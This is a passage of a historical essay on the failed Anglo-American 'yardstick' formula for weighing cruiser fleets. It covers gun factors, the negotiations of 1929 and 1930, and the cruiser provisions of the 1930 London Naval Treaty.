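Before the gun factor is applied, the fleets have equal totals. The United States has six more 8-inch cruisers than Britain, and newer ones, which gives it a lead of perhaps 65,000 equivalent tons in that type. Britain must therefore lead by about 65,000 in 6-inch cruisers. A 4 per cent discount on all 6-inch cruisers lowers Britain's total by about 2,600 equivalent tons more than it lowers the American total. To restore the balance, the Americans have to give up about 2,700 tons of new 6-inch cruisers, or roughly two fifths of a 7,000-ton ship. Ghormley may have rounded this to half a ship.

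With a lower gun factor of about 0.65, the Americans would have needed no new 6-inch cruisers. MacDonald's own estimates of large and small cruisers imply a range that includes this figure. His belief in the large cruiser would therefore have justified a smaller American fleet with the same number of 8-inch ships.

Hoover rounded four and a half down to four, and the Board rounded it back up to five. Each rounding changed the result by 3,500 tons, slightly more than Jones's gun factor did.

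The calculation also left the main question open, because Ghormley had started with the twenty-one 8-inch cruisers the Board wanted and worked out how many 6-inch cruisers would make up the balance. Such a formula gives only a total, which many different fleets can reach. The table below extends his results to the other numbers of 8-inch cruisers under discussion. It assumes any ships added or removed would be nearly new in 1936.

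| American 8-inch cruisers | New 6-inch cruisers needed, age only | New 6-inch cruisers needed, age and guns |
|---|---|---|
| 18, the British offer | 9.3 | 9.0 |
| 21, the Board's figure in September | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| 23, the Board's figure in August | 2.1 | 1.5 |

Every row counts as parity with the same fifty British cruisers.

### Three cruisers

On the evening of 11 September, Stimson told London that the two sides' experts differed "on only one point". The Americans wanted twenty-one 8-inch cruisers, and the British would accept only eighteen. The British had suggested replacing the other three with about four 6-inch cruisers. More recently, MacDonald had proposed that the Americans build all three at 10,000 tons but give them 6-inch guns.

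Two days later, Hoover explained the dispute to reporters on condition that they not attribute it to him. He said the question was whether 30,000 tons of American cruisers should be three ships with 8-inch guns or "four or five" with 6-inch guns. This was close to what Jones's formula would give, since a gun factor of 0.96 makes three new 8-inch cruisers equal to 31,250 tons of new 6-inch cruisers, or about four and a half ships of 7,000 tons. Hoover said he expected no difficulty over the gun factor. He also pointed out that each navy had about 1,200,000 tons of fighting ships, so a disagreement over 30,000 should not be impossible to settle.

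The British offer was fair by the American formula. The United States could give up three 8-inch cruisers, build four or five more 6-inch ones and still have parity. MacDonald's later proposal to put 6-inch guns on three 10,000-ton ships would have made even less difference, lowering the American total by only 1,200 equivalent tons under Jones's formula. But the Board rejected both substitutions because it valued the 8-inch cruiser for reasons that Jones's gun factor hardly reflected.

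Like the Americans, MacDonald took a position that contradicted his own valuation of the three ships. If a large cruiser was worth as much as he had told Dawes, three of them would have equalled about six to ten new 6-inch cruisers of 7,000 tons, and offering four or five in exchange would have left the Americans short.

This may be another reason why it suited Washington to keep its weights secret, although nothing in the telegrams confirms it. If MacDonald had known that the American gun factor was 0.96, he could have used it to argue for his eighteen cruisers, or attacked it as much too high.

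The Board's opposition also mattered politically. Stimson asked MacDonald to bear in mind that the Senate might reject a treaty the Board did not support. Dawes was furious with the officers and wrote in his journal that the Board should be "abolished or at once reorganized". On 17 September Hoover invited Admiral Pratt, who was friendlier to naval limitation, to the White House and briefed him on the talks.

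In a letter of 13 September, MacDonald mistakenly treated Hoover as having accepted 6-inch guns on the three 10,000-ton ships. Stimson corrected him through Dawes in a State Department telegram a few days later, saying that the American minimum was still twenty-one 8-inch cruisers and that the British had suggested all the substitutions. Stimson saw no way to go lower unless Britain reduced its own total. He was also annoyed that MacDonald had publicly described the gap between the two sides. He thought this would help American supporters of a larger navy, who would now resist any cut unless Britain made one too.

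Those supporters already had some reason to be pleased. The Spectator (1929) reported surprise in Washington at the high cruiser figure, which would take the United States beyond the fifteen-cruiser programme Congress had approved that year. The new figure was about 15,000 tons above the total for all American cruisers built, building or authorised, because the Americans would lose two 8-inch cruisers but gain five 6-inch cruisers that the Board had not wanted. It was also well above the 200,000 to 250,000 tons Stimson had hoped for in July. Even if he had meant equivalent tons, the September fleet would have come to about 280,000 by Jones's formula.

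Hoover was unhappy with this and wrote a letter proposing to shift the whole discussion towards a larger reduction. Stimson sent it to London in mid-September. Dawes thought the letter might frighten the British into giving way on the three cruisers, since the Admiralty would never support deeper cuts. He asked whether he should press MacDonald to settle before his trip to the United States. MacDonald sailed on 28 September, still offering the Americans eighteen 8-inch cruisers while they asked for twenty-one.

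## Why was the formula dropped?

Hoover told the General Board on 11 September 1929 that the yardstick was necessary, but according to Fanning, American and British leaders meeting in London agreed on 3 February 1930 that it was impossible. Between those dates, the formula seems to have gradually dropped out of the talks without anyone formally withdrawing it.

### Hoover and MacDonald on the Rapidan

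Stimson had wanted MacDonald to bring a naval officer to the United States. In a State Department telegram of mid-September, he admitted to Dawes that this had its dangers, but he feared that MacDonald would otherwise hold the Americans to what they said while refusing to commit himself for lack of technical advice. MacDonald brought only civilian advisers, so his side could hardly have checked a formula if Hoover had produced one.

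The two leaders talked on 5 and 6 October at Hoover's summer camp on the Rapidan River in Virginia. Nobody kept a stenographic record, so Hall had to rely mainly on the participants' memoranda. Hoover apparently did most of the talking. He raised the immunity of food ships in wartime and the future of British bases in the Western Hemisphere, and he later claimed to have offered to buy Bermuda, Trinidad and British Honduras as part of a debt settlement.

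Hoover hinted that the United States might accept eighteen 8-inch and seventeen 6-inch cruisers as parity with the planned British cruiser fleet. He wanted both sides to keep these figures confidential until the conference. MacDonald reported that Hoover seemed as anxious as the British to get down to eighteen 8-inch ships, but saw no way to do it while Britain insisted on 339,000 tons of cruisers and fourteen replacement ships.

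Hoover's hint did not match the American formula. If his seventeen 6-inch ships included the ten Omahas, he was asking for seven new ones. Extending the September calculation to eighteen 8-inch cruisers gives about nine new ships. So less than a month after insisting on the yardstick, Hoover was willing to consider a fleet about two ships short of what it required, probably because he hoped that Britain would reduce its own total. Neither Hall's account of the talks nor the four principles he lists from Britain's 7 October invitations to the London conference mention the yardstick. One principle was Anglo-American parity in each category by the end of 1936, but the invitations left open how to measure it.

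### Pratt takes Jones's place

Hoover and Stimson were also changing their naval advisers. Admiral Pratt had advised American delegations at Versailles and at the Washington conference, where his support for limitation estranged him from many fellow officers. He valued agreements for their political benefits and thought the United States would never fight Britain. Price records that Hoover let Pratt choose the other naval advisers for the London conference, subject to Stimson's approval.

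The General Board had written the American position for Geneva in 1927, and Joseph Cotton, the Under-Secretary of State, was determined to keep it from doing so again. On 10 October he advised Stimson not to ask for another report, because the last one had given the delegates rigid instructions. He wrote of the Board's members, "They regard their report as a classic; I regard it as very bad."

The Board campaigned to bring Jones out of retirement, and he went to London as one of two senior advisers. Braisted suspects that Stimson included Jones because he was too distinguished to leave out. Pratt told his wife that Stimson was already seeking Pratt's advice before they sailed, and that Jones seemed unable to adjust.

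The change mattered for the yardstick because Jones and the Board had written the only two serious formulas. Pratt thought the fighting strength of fleets could be measured reasonably well, but he had no formula of his own to defend. He was also willing to accept fewer 8-inch cruisers to get a treaty.

### The hearings in London

The conference opened on 21 January 1930. Four days later, Senator David Reed of Pennsylvania, one of the American delegates, gave Pratt an outline plan, which Commander Harold Train and Captain W. W. Smyth had to turn into a full one. According to Hall, who uses Train's daily log, the officers argued heatedly about going below twenty-one 8-inch cruisers. Pratt ended the argument by ruling that the plan would have eighteen because Reed and the other civilians wanted that number.

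Citing Raymond O'Connor's *Perilous Equilibrium* (1962) and a biography of Pratt, Price says instead that Stimson developed the eighteen-cruiser plan at a meeting with MacDonald in early February. Train's log is probably the better evidence, since he wrote it at the time and helped draft the plan. Neither account describes anyone using the yardstick to arrive at eighteen.

Pratt showed the plan to Jones and the technical staff on 27 January. It cut three of the Board's 8-inch cruisers and raised the allowance of new 6-inch ships from 35,000 tons to 70,000. Jones wanted to restore the Board's figures. In Braisted's account, Pratt argued that 6-inch cruisers could control the routes to the Caribbean and South America while the American fleet was in the West Indies. Jones retorted that the British fleet would then head for Halifax. When Pratt asked Jones why he had made no recommendation to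 the delegation, Jones said nobody had asked him for one.

The delegates heard both sides the next day. Captain Van Keuren attacked the design of the 8-inch cruiser and argued that giving up some of these ships would free enough tonnage for several useful 6-inch ones. Jones replied that the plan would cost more because it required more ships. The delegation's fleet did require more ships, with thirty-eight cruisers to the Board's thirty-six. Reed asked Jones whether he would prefer a 9,000-ton cruiser with 6-inch guns to the 8-inch type. Jones chose the 8-inch guns but wanted the United States to keep the option of either.

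On 3 February Stimson, Reed, Adams and Dwight Morrow, the ambassador to Mexico, met MacDonald and his foreign secretary, Arthur Henderson. According to Fanning, they agreed on the "impossibility" of a yardstick. MacDonald then said that the Admiralty would not accept twenty-one American 8-inch cruisers. He offered fifteen, with any number of smaller ships, and later conceded eighteen if the Americans reduced their total from 339,000 tons to 315,000.

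At Jones's last hearing, the next day, Stimson remarked on the "futility" of the yardstick, and Jones answered that it was meant only for specific programmes at a particular time. Jones added that the British were repeating their Geneva tactics "on a reduced scale", by cutting the types of ship that suited the United States and increasing those that suited Britain. Pratt said the plan would give the United States incomparably the most powerful navy in the world, and Jones replied that it would weaken the country's relative sea power.

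The American delegates accepted eighteen heavy cruisers. Stimson cabled Hoover that they could insist on twenty-one only "with great danger" to the conference, and Hoover approved the plan on 5 February. Jones dissociated himself from the plan in a letter to Pratt, fell ill and went home later that month.

His answer to Stimson was more than an excuse, because the programmes he had designed the comparison for no longer existed. He had suggested the comparison when the Americans planned twenty-three 8-inch cruisers and hoped for a ceiling of 300,000 tons. A year later they planned eighteen, and the British total was 339,000 tons.

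### Disputed weights and secret weights

One explanation for the formula's failure is that its weights had no neutral basis. The London hearings support this, because the delegates gave up the yardstick only days after their own officers had disagreed about the value of a 6-inch cruiser. Fanning found that the officers were discussing different 6-inch guns. The General Board compared the 8-inch gun with the older 6-inch gun on the Omahas, while Pratt meant a new one that fired faster. A gun factor based on one of these 6-inch guns would have been wrong for the other.

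British gunnery trials set eight 6-inch guns against four 8-inch guns, and the results suggested that the 8-inch gun was potentially better, despite its defects. Officials still recommended the 6-inch gun, partly because it was cheaper and partly because they had failed to develop a satisfactory 8-inch one. Sir Charles Madden, the professional head of the Royal Navy, also objected that choosing the larger gun would amount to confessing that British policy at Geneva "was incorrect and has been reversed".

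Madden's remark also supports a less charitable explanation, that each side would choose whatever weights justified the fleet it already wanted. The American calculation in September had started from the number of 8-inch cruisers the Board wanted, and Stimson recalled Jones calling the yardstick "camouflage". British journalists were not neutral either. The *Daily Telegraph* comparison that The Post reprinted in January 1930 counted naval aircraft, which gave the United States a lead of 10 to 1.7, although the original formula had not included aircraft.

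Still, both problems already existed in the spring of 1929, and Dawes had expected a compromise between rival definitions from the start. If biased weights were enough to make the two governments drop the formula, they should have dropped it that summer. These problems are a better explanation of why the formula could not show which side was right than of why the governments stopped trying to negotiate one.

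Secrecy is a more specific explanation. Without the American weights, the British could not check an American result or propose a different number. The agreement of 3 February was odd because MacDonald accepted that a formula he had never seen was impossible. But Stimson could have ended the secrecy with a telegram at any time after the summer. The fact that he did not, and Fanning's evidence that Stimson and Hoover were backing away from the yardstick, both suggest that Stimson had already lost interest in making it a shared instrument.

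### Japan's share of the 8-inch cruisers

The American formula compared two fleets, but the conference had to satisfy at least three navies. Japan wanted 70 per cent of American strength in 8-inch cruisers, while the United States wanted to hold it to 60 per cent. Japan already had twelve of these ships, and the British Empire had fifteen. The number that the United States chose would therefore affect the balance between Britain and Japan:

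| American 8-inch cruisers | Japan's share at 60 per cent | Japan's share at 70 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 10.8 | 12.6 |
| 21 | 12.6 | 14.7 |
| 23 | 13.8 | 16.1 |

In the summer of 1929, MacDonald had warned that if the Americans had twenty-three 8-inch-gun cruisers, Japan could claim sixteen, one more than Britain. Price attributes MacDonald's calculation to the Washington ratio of 5:3, but that would give Japan only about fourteen. Sixteen fits the 70 per cent that Japan was seeking. If the Americans had eighteen, MacDonald expected Japan to claim thirteen and thought it might settle for twelve.

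If the United States had twenty-one 8-inch cruisers, Japan could claim almost as many as the entire British Empire. According to Stimson, everyone in the delegation feared that Australia and New Zealand would then want more cruisers, which would leave the United States with parity with Britain but not with the British Empire.

The yardstick could not settle how many 8-inch cruisers the United States should have, because an American fleet with either eighteen or twenty-one could equal the British fleet, given the right number of 6-inch ships. But choosing twenty-one would raise Japan's claim by two 8-inch ships. Changing the gun factor would alter the number of 6-inch ships without resolving the question of 8-inch ships.

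In theory, the conference could have offered Japan a share of American equivalent tonnage instead of a share of each type. But according to Webster, in *British Signals Intelligence and the London Naval Conference, 1930*, Japanese admirals regarded 8-inch cruisers as "semi-capital" ships that could help make up for their lower allowance of battleships, and they wanted 70 per cent of that type in particular. The British and Americans cared more about holding Japan to 60 per cent in 8-inch cruisers than in any other class, so neither side was likely to accept extra small ships as a substitute.

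Stimson had suspected that MacDonald was using Japan as a pretext to bring down the American figure, but the Japanese evidence suggests that the concern was real. Ambassador Matsudaira told MacDonald that Japan would accept eighteen American 8-inch cruisers and fifteen British ones if it could have twelve. On 8 February the Japanese Admiralty complained in a telegram to its delegates that the Americans would use their retreat from twenty-one to resist Japan's 70 per cent claim, and called the concession "nothing more than a 'bargain'". British codebreakers did not decipher the telegram until 14 March, so it could not have influenced the American decision, but it shows that Japanese officers linked the American number to their own.

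Some American officers saw that the number of 8-inch ships the United States built would affect what Japan would accept. Admiral Hepburn, Pratt's chief of staff, recommended building as few as possible so that Japan would accept 60 per cent. But Braisted found no sign in the American naval papers that Jones or the Board had seriously considered Japan's probable demands when they negotiated with the British.

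Stimson was moving away from general rules with Japan too. In November 1929 he told the Japanese ambassador in Washington that "ratio" might be an unfortunate word at the conference, and that the settlement might depend on "actual conditions in ships". Japan's claim probably best explains why the Americans had to discuss the number of 8-inch cruisers directly, but it does not show that they had to abandon a formula for the rest of the fleet.

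### The Board and the Senate

Stimson worried that the Senate would side with the General Board, so the Americans may have dropped the formula to please the Board.

This explanation is difficult to accept because the delegation then did something the Board disliked at least as much. In a memorandum of 7 January, the Board had said it would accept eighteen 8-inch cruisers only if the total for each navy fell to 250,000 tons. The delegation accepted eighteen with a much higher total. Two of its members, Senator Reed and the Democratic leader in the Senate, Joseph Robinson, cabled colleagues in Washington to prepare the Senate for the lower number. According to Price, many members of the Foreign Relations Committee had not heard of the Board when its officers testified that spring.

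The Board's political allies also had a difficult autumn. William Shearer, a journalist and lobbyist, had sued several shipbuilders for money he said they owed him for his work at the Geneva conference, where he had opposed an agreement. Hoover encouraged Congress to investigate and told Stimson that the case might be a "useful public example". Hall thinks the scandal and MacDonald's popular tour left the campaign for a bigger navy at its weakest since the war.

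Fear of the Senate may still have been a minor reason for dropping the formula. If the treaty had included a gun factor rather than just listing ships and tons, the delegates would have had to defend that number against the officers who knew most about it.

### A direct bargain over three ships

By the autumn of 1929 only three American ships were in dispute, and Stimson told Dawes in a State Department telegram that he could not believe the conference would leave so small a gap open. The formula had been useful when nobody knew how to compare the two fleets, but it was a cumbersome way to settle a dispute over three ships.

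The ships were also easy to give up. The Poverty Bay Herald (1930) reported on 8 February that the American plan would sacrifice five of the 10,000-ton cruisers in the 1929 programme, but "exclusively in blueprints", because work on them had not begun. The Board had already given up two of the five in September.

Stimson made the American offer public in early February, and Time printed his terms. The United States would have eighteen large cruisers to Britain's fifteen, an advantage of 30,000 tons, and Britain would have 42,000 tons more in small cruisers. Each country could also duplicate the other's cruiser fleet exactly. The magazine credited this idea to Hoover, as it had credited him with the yardstick the year before.

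If Britain kept its 339,000 tons, these terms would give the United States 327,000. That is exactly halfway between the 339,000 and 315,000 tons that Fanning mentions in connection with MacDonald's demand on 3 February. The figure looks more like a compromise than the result of a formula, though the match may be a coincidence.

The table below compares the American fleets under discussion with what the formula would have required. Each fleet also includes the ten Omahas, at 7,050 tons each. The new 6-inch cruisers are assumed to displace 7,000 tons each.

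| American fleet | 8-inch cruisers | New 6-inch cruisers | New 6-inch cruisers by Jones's formula | Total tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Board, 11 September | 21 | 5 | 4.5 | 315,500 |
| Hoover's hint, 6 October | 18 | 7 | 9.0 | about 299,500 |
| Delegation's plan, 27 January | 18 | 10 | 9.0 | about 320,500 |
| Stimson's public offer, February | 18 | about 11 | 9.0 | about 327,000 |

The January plan was within one ship of the formula's result. The yardstick would therefore not have prevented this settlement, so that was not why the Americans abandoned it. If they had shown the British their weights and insisted on them, they would have ended up with slightly fewer ships than they asked for in February.

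They also continued to exchange one type of ship for another. In the January plan, the Americans gave up 30,000 tons of 8-inch cruisers for 35,000 tons of 6-inch cruisers, which implies a gun factor of 0.86. Stimson's public offer would have let Britain exchange 42,000 tons of small cruisers for 30,000 tons of large ones, which implies a factor of about 0.71. The factor in the final offer was far below Jones's 0.96 and within the range that MacDonald's estimates had implied for new ships.

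The negotiators could agree on an exchange without agreeing on its justification. An American could regard the extra 6-inch tonnage as compensation for lost range, while a British minister could regard it as a concession made to keep Japan's claim down. A formula would have required them to set a general value for a 6-inch cruiser and would have bound them to that value when they discussed the next ship.

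The negotiators seem to have dropped the formula when they did because they had little use left for it. In August 1929, Stimson had needed a formula to justify a gap of 10 per cent between the totals for British and American cruiser tonnage. By February 1930 the gap was less than 4 per cent, and Japan had made the number of 8-inch cruisers more important than the total.

### Did it succeed as diplomacy?

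Some historians judge the yardstick more kindly than Stimson did. Braisted credits it with bringing the Americans and British "to fresh negotiations and agreement". On this view, it mattered little that nobody used the formula, because its real purpose was to get the two governments talking.

After Geneva, the British could not accept American parity without knowing which ships it would apply to, and the Americans would not accept a lower status. Gibson's proposal arguably gave both governments a reason to start again without admitting they had been wrong in 1927. MacDonald could tell the Admiralty that parity would take account of Britain's older and smaller ships, and Hoover could tell Americans that he had conceded nothing. They agreed on the principle first and left the difficult question of numbers for later.

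The yardstick's vagueness made it a poor measure but helped the talks. If Gibson had announced a gun factor of 0.96 in April, the Admiralty could have attacked it at once, and the talks might have gone straight back to the argument over guns. As long as the weights stayed secret, each side could imagine a formula that favoured it.

The governments also had other reasons to negotiate. Fanning notes that Stanley Baldwin, MacDonald's predecessor, had decided before losing office to hold private negotiations before another conference. MacDonald was also under pressure to save money, and he had lowered his figure to fifty cruisers without seeing the formula. The yardstick probably made the talks easier to begin, but there is much less evidence that it produced the later concessions.

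The yardstick also caused problems, including the confusion after the White House meeting. If Hoover had only wanted a way to restart the talks, he would have had little reason to insist on the calculation at that meeting.

Christopher Hall gives more credit to the meeting on the Rapidan. He thinks Dawes and Gibson had already laid the basis for a cruiser agreement in London, and that personal contact between Hoover and MacDonald supplied the will to complete it. Michael Hall sees a "new realism" on both sides by the time of the conference (*Anglo-American Relations and Naval Policy, 1919-1930*, 1990). Hoover also judged the result by its effect on relations. His *Statement About the London Naval Conference* (April 1930) praised the end of naval competition between the greatest powers and the "burial of the fears and suspicions" that it had caused.

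Christopher Hall argues more broadly that the naval treaties of the period let Britain give up its supremacy gracefully under the name of parity, with little friction and little recognition of what was happening. If he is right, an exact measure of the two fleets might have done more harm than good, because it would have shown the British public how much its government was conceding.

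## What did the 1930 treaty put in the formula's place?

The London Naval Treaty of 22 April 1930 limited cruisers in plain tons, with no discount for age or guns. The negotiators avoided having to weigh 8-inch cruisers against 6-inch ones by giving each type its own limit, and they set each country's tonnage of each type by bargaining. France and Italy also signed the treaty, but its cruiser limits bound only the United States, the British Commonwealth and Japan.

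### Two kinds of cruiser

Article 15, as reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, puts cruisers with a gun of more than 6.1 inches (155 millimetres) in calibre in sub-category (a) and all others in sub-category (b). In practice these were the 8-inch and 6-inch cruisers. Article 16 limits the tonnage of each type that a country could have in service on 31 December 1936, when most of the treaty would expire. It also limits the number of 8-inch ships.

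| | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-inch cruisers, maximum number | 18 | 15 | 12 |
| 8-inch cruisers, tons | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| 6-inch cruisers, tons | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Both types, tons | 323,500 | 339,000 | 208,850 |

The treaty set no cap on the number of 6-inch cruisers, so Britain could divide its larger allowance among as many small ships as it liked. Separate limits also allowed Japan to receive 60 per cent of the American tonnage in 8-inch cruisers, as Washington wanted, and 70 per cent in 6-inch cruisers. A single weighted total would have forced Washington and Tokyo to agree on one percentage.

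The 6.1-inch line also put four older British ships, the Hawkins class with their 7.5-inch guns, in the same group as the 8-inch cruisers. Britain therefore had nineteen ships for fifteen places. On 16 April a member of Parliament, Commander Southby, called the four among the navy's most efficient cruisers and asked for an assurance that they would be kept. According to Hansard (1930), A. V. Alexander replied for the Admiralty that Britain could replace all four by the end of 1936.

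Britain could replace these four ships with 6-inch cruisers. Otherwise, a country could replace an old cruiser only with one of the same type, as the governments confirmed in an exchange of notes that spring.

### The right to copy the other fleet

Separate limits still left the Americans and the British with different fleets, and politicians in either country could complain that the other had the better one. The American delegation proposed letting each country copy the other's fleet. On 4 February Stimson cabled Hoover a plan with two versions of each cruiser fleet, which the U.S. Department of State printed in its *Foreign Relations* papers for 1930.

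| Fleet in the February plan | 8-inch cruisers | 8-inch tons | 6-inch tons | Total tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 180,000 | 147,000 | 327,000 |
| United States, using its option | 15 | 150,000 | 189,000 | 339,000 |
| Great Britain | 15 | 146,800 | 192,200 | 339,000 |
| Great Britain, using its option | 18 | 176,800 | 150,200 | 327,000 |

Senator Robinson, one of the delegates, wrote to Claude Swanson, the senior Democrat on the Senate Naval Affairs Committee, that the fleets could now match "ship for ship, ton for ton, and gun for gun", and thanked him for suggesting the idea. Time had credited Hoover with the idea. Robinson's message is probably better evidence, although he wanted Swanson's support and so had a reason to flatter him. Joseph Cotton, who was running the State Department in Stimson's absence, thought Swanson was very pleased with the plan. Frederick Hale,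 the committee's Republican chairman, did not like it.

The option made a formula unnecessary because the two governments did not have to agree on what a 6-inch cruiser was worth. If the Americans came to think the British fleet was stronger, they could build one like it, so if they kept their own, they presumably thought it at least as good for their purposes. The same reasoning applied to the British, and neither government had grounds for complaint even if they disagreed about guns. Economists now call such a division envy-free.

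Rear Admiral Chase of the General Board told the senators that duplicating ships to obtain parity was "fundamentally unsound". Rear Admiral Hough, also of the Board, pointed out that the United States could reach parity in tonnage by choosing fifteen 8-inch cruisers, but would then have many ships that did not suit it. This objection to copying is reasonable, but the offer did not require it. The objection was also no reason to prefer the yardstick, which took even less account of what each country needed.

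A more practical weakness was that the two options were not equally useful, because the United States still had most of its cruisers to build and Britain did not. The treaty left out the British option, perhaps because three more British 8-inch cruisers would have led Japan to ask for more too.

### The rate in Article 18

The American option became Article 18. The United States expected to finish fifteen 8-inch cruisers by 1935, and for each of the three others it was allowed, it could substitute 15,166 tons of 6-inch cruisers. If 10,000 tons of 8-inch cruisers are treated as equal to 15,166 tons of 6-inch cruisers, the implied gun factor is 10,000 / 15,166, or about 0.66. Jones's factor of 0.96 would have given the Americans only about 10,400 tons for each ship.

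The figure of 15,166 tons comes from matching the British total, so 0.66 is not a new estimate of what the guns were worth. With fifteen 8-inch cruisers and the standard allowance of 6-inch ships, the Americans would have had 293,500 tons, 45,500 short of Britain's 339,000. Dividing that gap by the three possible substitutions gives 15,166 tons each, rounded down. Making all three would have left the United States two tons below Britain.

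The February plan supports this explanation. It gave the Americans 42,000 tons of 6-inch cruisers in exchange for three 8-inch ships, or 14,000 tons for each ship. Between February and April, the negotiators cut the basic American allowance of 6-inch cruisers by 3,500 tons. The total the Americans could reach by substitution stayed at the British figure, so each exchange had to grow by a third of 3,500 tons, from 14,000 to just over 15,166. This lowered the implied gun factor from 0.71 to 0.66 without requiring any change of opinion about gunnery.

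Hoover (1930) used another comparison to defend the treaty, describing the dispute with the Board as a choice between 30,000 tons of 8-inch cruisers and 38,500 tons of 6-inch ones. He was apparently comparing the treaty with the Board's fleet of September 1929, which had three more 8-inch cruisers and about 38,000 fewer tons of 6-inch ones.

| Comparison | 8-inch tons | 6-inch tons treated as equal | Implied gun factor |
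|---|---|---|---|
| Jones's formula, June 1929 | 10,000 | about 10,400 | 0.96 |
| February plan | 30,000 | 42,000 | 0.71 |
| Article 18 | 10,000 | 15,166 | 0.66 |
| Hoover's defence of the treaty | 30,000 | 38,500 | 0.78 |
| Difference between the British and American limits | 33,200 | 48,700 | 0.68 |

The last row compares each country's extra tonnage. If the fleets were equal, and we ignore age, the 33,200 extra tons of American 8-inch cruisers must have balanced the 48,700 extra tons of British 6-inch cruisers.

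The United States never used the option and eventually built all eighteen 8-inch cruisers, which suggests that it valued each of the last three at more than 15,166 tons of 6-inch ships. But the larger tonnage would also have cost more to build and man, so the choice is not reliable evidence of fighting value.

### Age, transfers and exempt ships

The treaty kept age as a rule about when a country could replace a ship. Annex I set the life of a cruiser over 3,000 tons at twenty years from completion, or sixteen if it was laid down before 1920. In February the Americans had proposed twenty years for all cruisers. The shorter life mainly helped Britain, which had built many cruisers during the war. A British cruiser completed in 1917 became replaceable in 1933 instead of 1937.

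The negotiators dealt with age by controlling how fast Britain could build. To stop Britain from renewing its whole wartime fleet at once, Article 20 let it complete only 91,000 tons of replacement cruisers before the end of 1936, apart from those already under construction. The sixteen-year and twenty-year lives outlasted most of the 1930 limits, since they appear again in the 1936 treaty printed in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*.

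Unlike the American formulas, the treaty did not discount a ship as it aged, so a nineteen-year-old cruiser used up as much of the allowance as a new one of the same tonnage. In October 1930 the General Board argued that the balance would fail unless the navies had "vessels of comparable useful remaining life", according to Andrade's *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937*. The Board was asking Congress for new ships at the time.

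Stimson had wanted the yardstick to set the exchange rate for moving tonnage between categories. Article 17 instead allowed ton-for-ton transfers between 6-inch cruisers and destroyers, up to 10 per cent of the limit for the type that gained. Britain could therefore add up to 19,220 tons of 6-inch cruisers by giving up the same tonnage of destroyers. Stimson's own formula of July 1929 had valued a ton of destroyer at 90 per cent of a ton of small cruiser. By that measure, the largest British transfer would have gained about 1,900 tons too many. Because the transfers were small, a wrong rate did not matter much. It would have mattered more for 8-inch cruisers, but no navy could transfer tonnage into or out of that category.

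The treaty also in effect gives some ships a weight of zero, since navies could build as many of them as they wanted. In February Cotton had asked the delegation to revive the idea of a separate class of slow, lightly armed police cruisers. The closest provision is Article 8, which exempts warships of 600 to 2,000 tons if they carry no torpedoes, go no faster than 20 knots, and have no gun above 6.1 inches and at most four above 3 inches.

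### The General Board's objections

The Board's officers had opposed the division into two types since Geneva, and they attacked it again at Senate hearings in May. Rear Admiral Bristol, who chaired the Board's executive committee, said that its members unanimously favoured building only 10,000-ton, 8-inch cruisers, according to the United Press Association's *American Opposition*. Rear Admiral Reeves complained that the delegates had given up each country's right to choose its own type of ship. Rear Admiral Coontz, who was not on the Board, predicted that the United States would be unable to escape the division at any later conference.

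Adams answered that every other country except Italy had favoured the division, and that the delegates had resisted it before giving way. Rear Admiral Moffett, the chief of naval aviation, regretted the change but did not believe there could have been an agreement without it.

The officers also denied that the treaty gave the United States parity, by nine witnesses to four in the abstract printed by the U.S. Senate. Part of their case rested on Article 18, which barred the United States from completing its last three 8-inch cruisers, the sixteenth to eighteenth, before 1936, 1937 and 1938 respectively. Adams said that this was a concession to Japan. If the Americans built 8-inch ships, these dates would leave them with at most 303,500 tons of completed cruisers when the treaty expired, compared with Britain's 339,000.

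Reeves calculated a much larger gap of about 88,000 tons. He counted both the replacements that Britain could have under construction by the end of 1936 and the old ships they would replace. This is a fair way to estimate British strength a few years later, but it exaggerates the size of the 1936 fleet.

The officers who criticized the plan were right that an American fleet with eighteen 8-inch cruisers would have less tonnage than the British one. But they also thought an 8-inch cruiser was worth much more than a 6-inch one. Admiral Pratt replied that if the Americans built all 8-inch ships and the British all 6-inch ones, equal tonnage would give the United States superiority.

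The lack of an agreed rate also left a gap in Article 21, which let a country exceed its limits if building by an outside power threatened it. The other two countries could then make a proportionate increase. The Americans disagreed about whether they could build 8-inch cruisers if Britain used the article to build 6-inch ones. Adams and Jones thought they could, but Pratt and Senator Reed did not. Andrade notes that nobody settled the question, and that it never mattered because no country invoked the article.

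### Ratification and the British critics

Papers Past's *Mr. Stimson's Defence* reports that Stimson told the Foreign Relations Committee the treaty rested throughout on the advice of American naval experts. One reason he gave for including smaller cruisers was that no navy had tested the new 8-inch type in battle. His claim about the experts was true of Pratt and the officers who agreed with him, but most officers who testified that month preferred the 8-inch ship.

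Hoover called the Senate into special session in July. In his opening message, *Message Regarding London Naval Treaty* (1930), he blamed "misinformation and misrepresentation" on people who opposed all naval limitation. Some senators tried to change the treaty by attaching reservations. One from Hiram Johnson of California would have let the United States build cruisers with either size of gun, whatever the limits. This would have removed the division by gun size that had made the agreement possible, and the Senate rejected it by a large majority. Hale proposed a milder reservation, stating that the United States did not accept the division as a permanent principle.

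On 21 July the Senate approved the treaty by 58 votes to 9, according to the Press Association's *London Naval Treaty*. The only reservation the report records as passing, from George Norris of Nebraska, denied approval to any secret understandings. Andrade found that the nine opponents were generally the senators who most wanted a bigger navy. The Board's testimony had therefore persuaded few senators who did not already share its aims, although the vote was on the whole treaty, not just on guns.

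Some critics in Britain thought that the government had given up too many cruisers, and Stimson mentioned this criticism to the senators as a sign of British good faith. The Spectator (1930), however, welcomed the reduction to fifty cruisers and reported the American delegates' conviction that Britain was "not measuring her Fleet by ours".

Joseph Kenworthy, a Labour member of Parliament, complained that the treaty did not reduce cruisers. At his request, Alexander gave the Commons the tonnage of completed cruisers under twenty years old. The table below compares those figures with the treaty limits.

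| | Completed cruisers, April 1930 (tons) | Treaty limit (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| British Empire | 327,111 | 339,000 |
| United States | 90,500 | 323,500 |
| Japan | 166,815 | 208,850 |

Kenworthy correctly pointed out that the treaty's limits allowed all three fleets to grow, the American one very substantially. Alexander called this unfair because it ignored ships under construction and the programmes that the treaty had cut short. He had a point, since American law already authorised a much larger fleet. An agreement based on parity could hardly have produced a smaller American cruiser fleet unless Britain had scrapped most of its own.

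### Fifteen guns on a large hull

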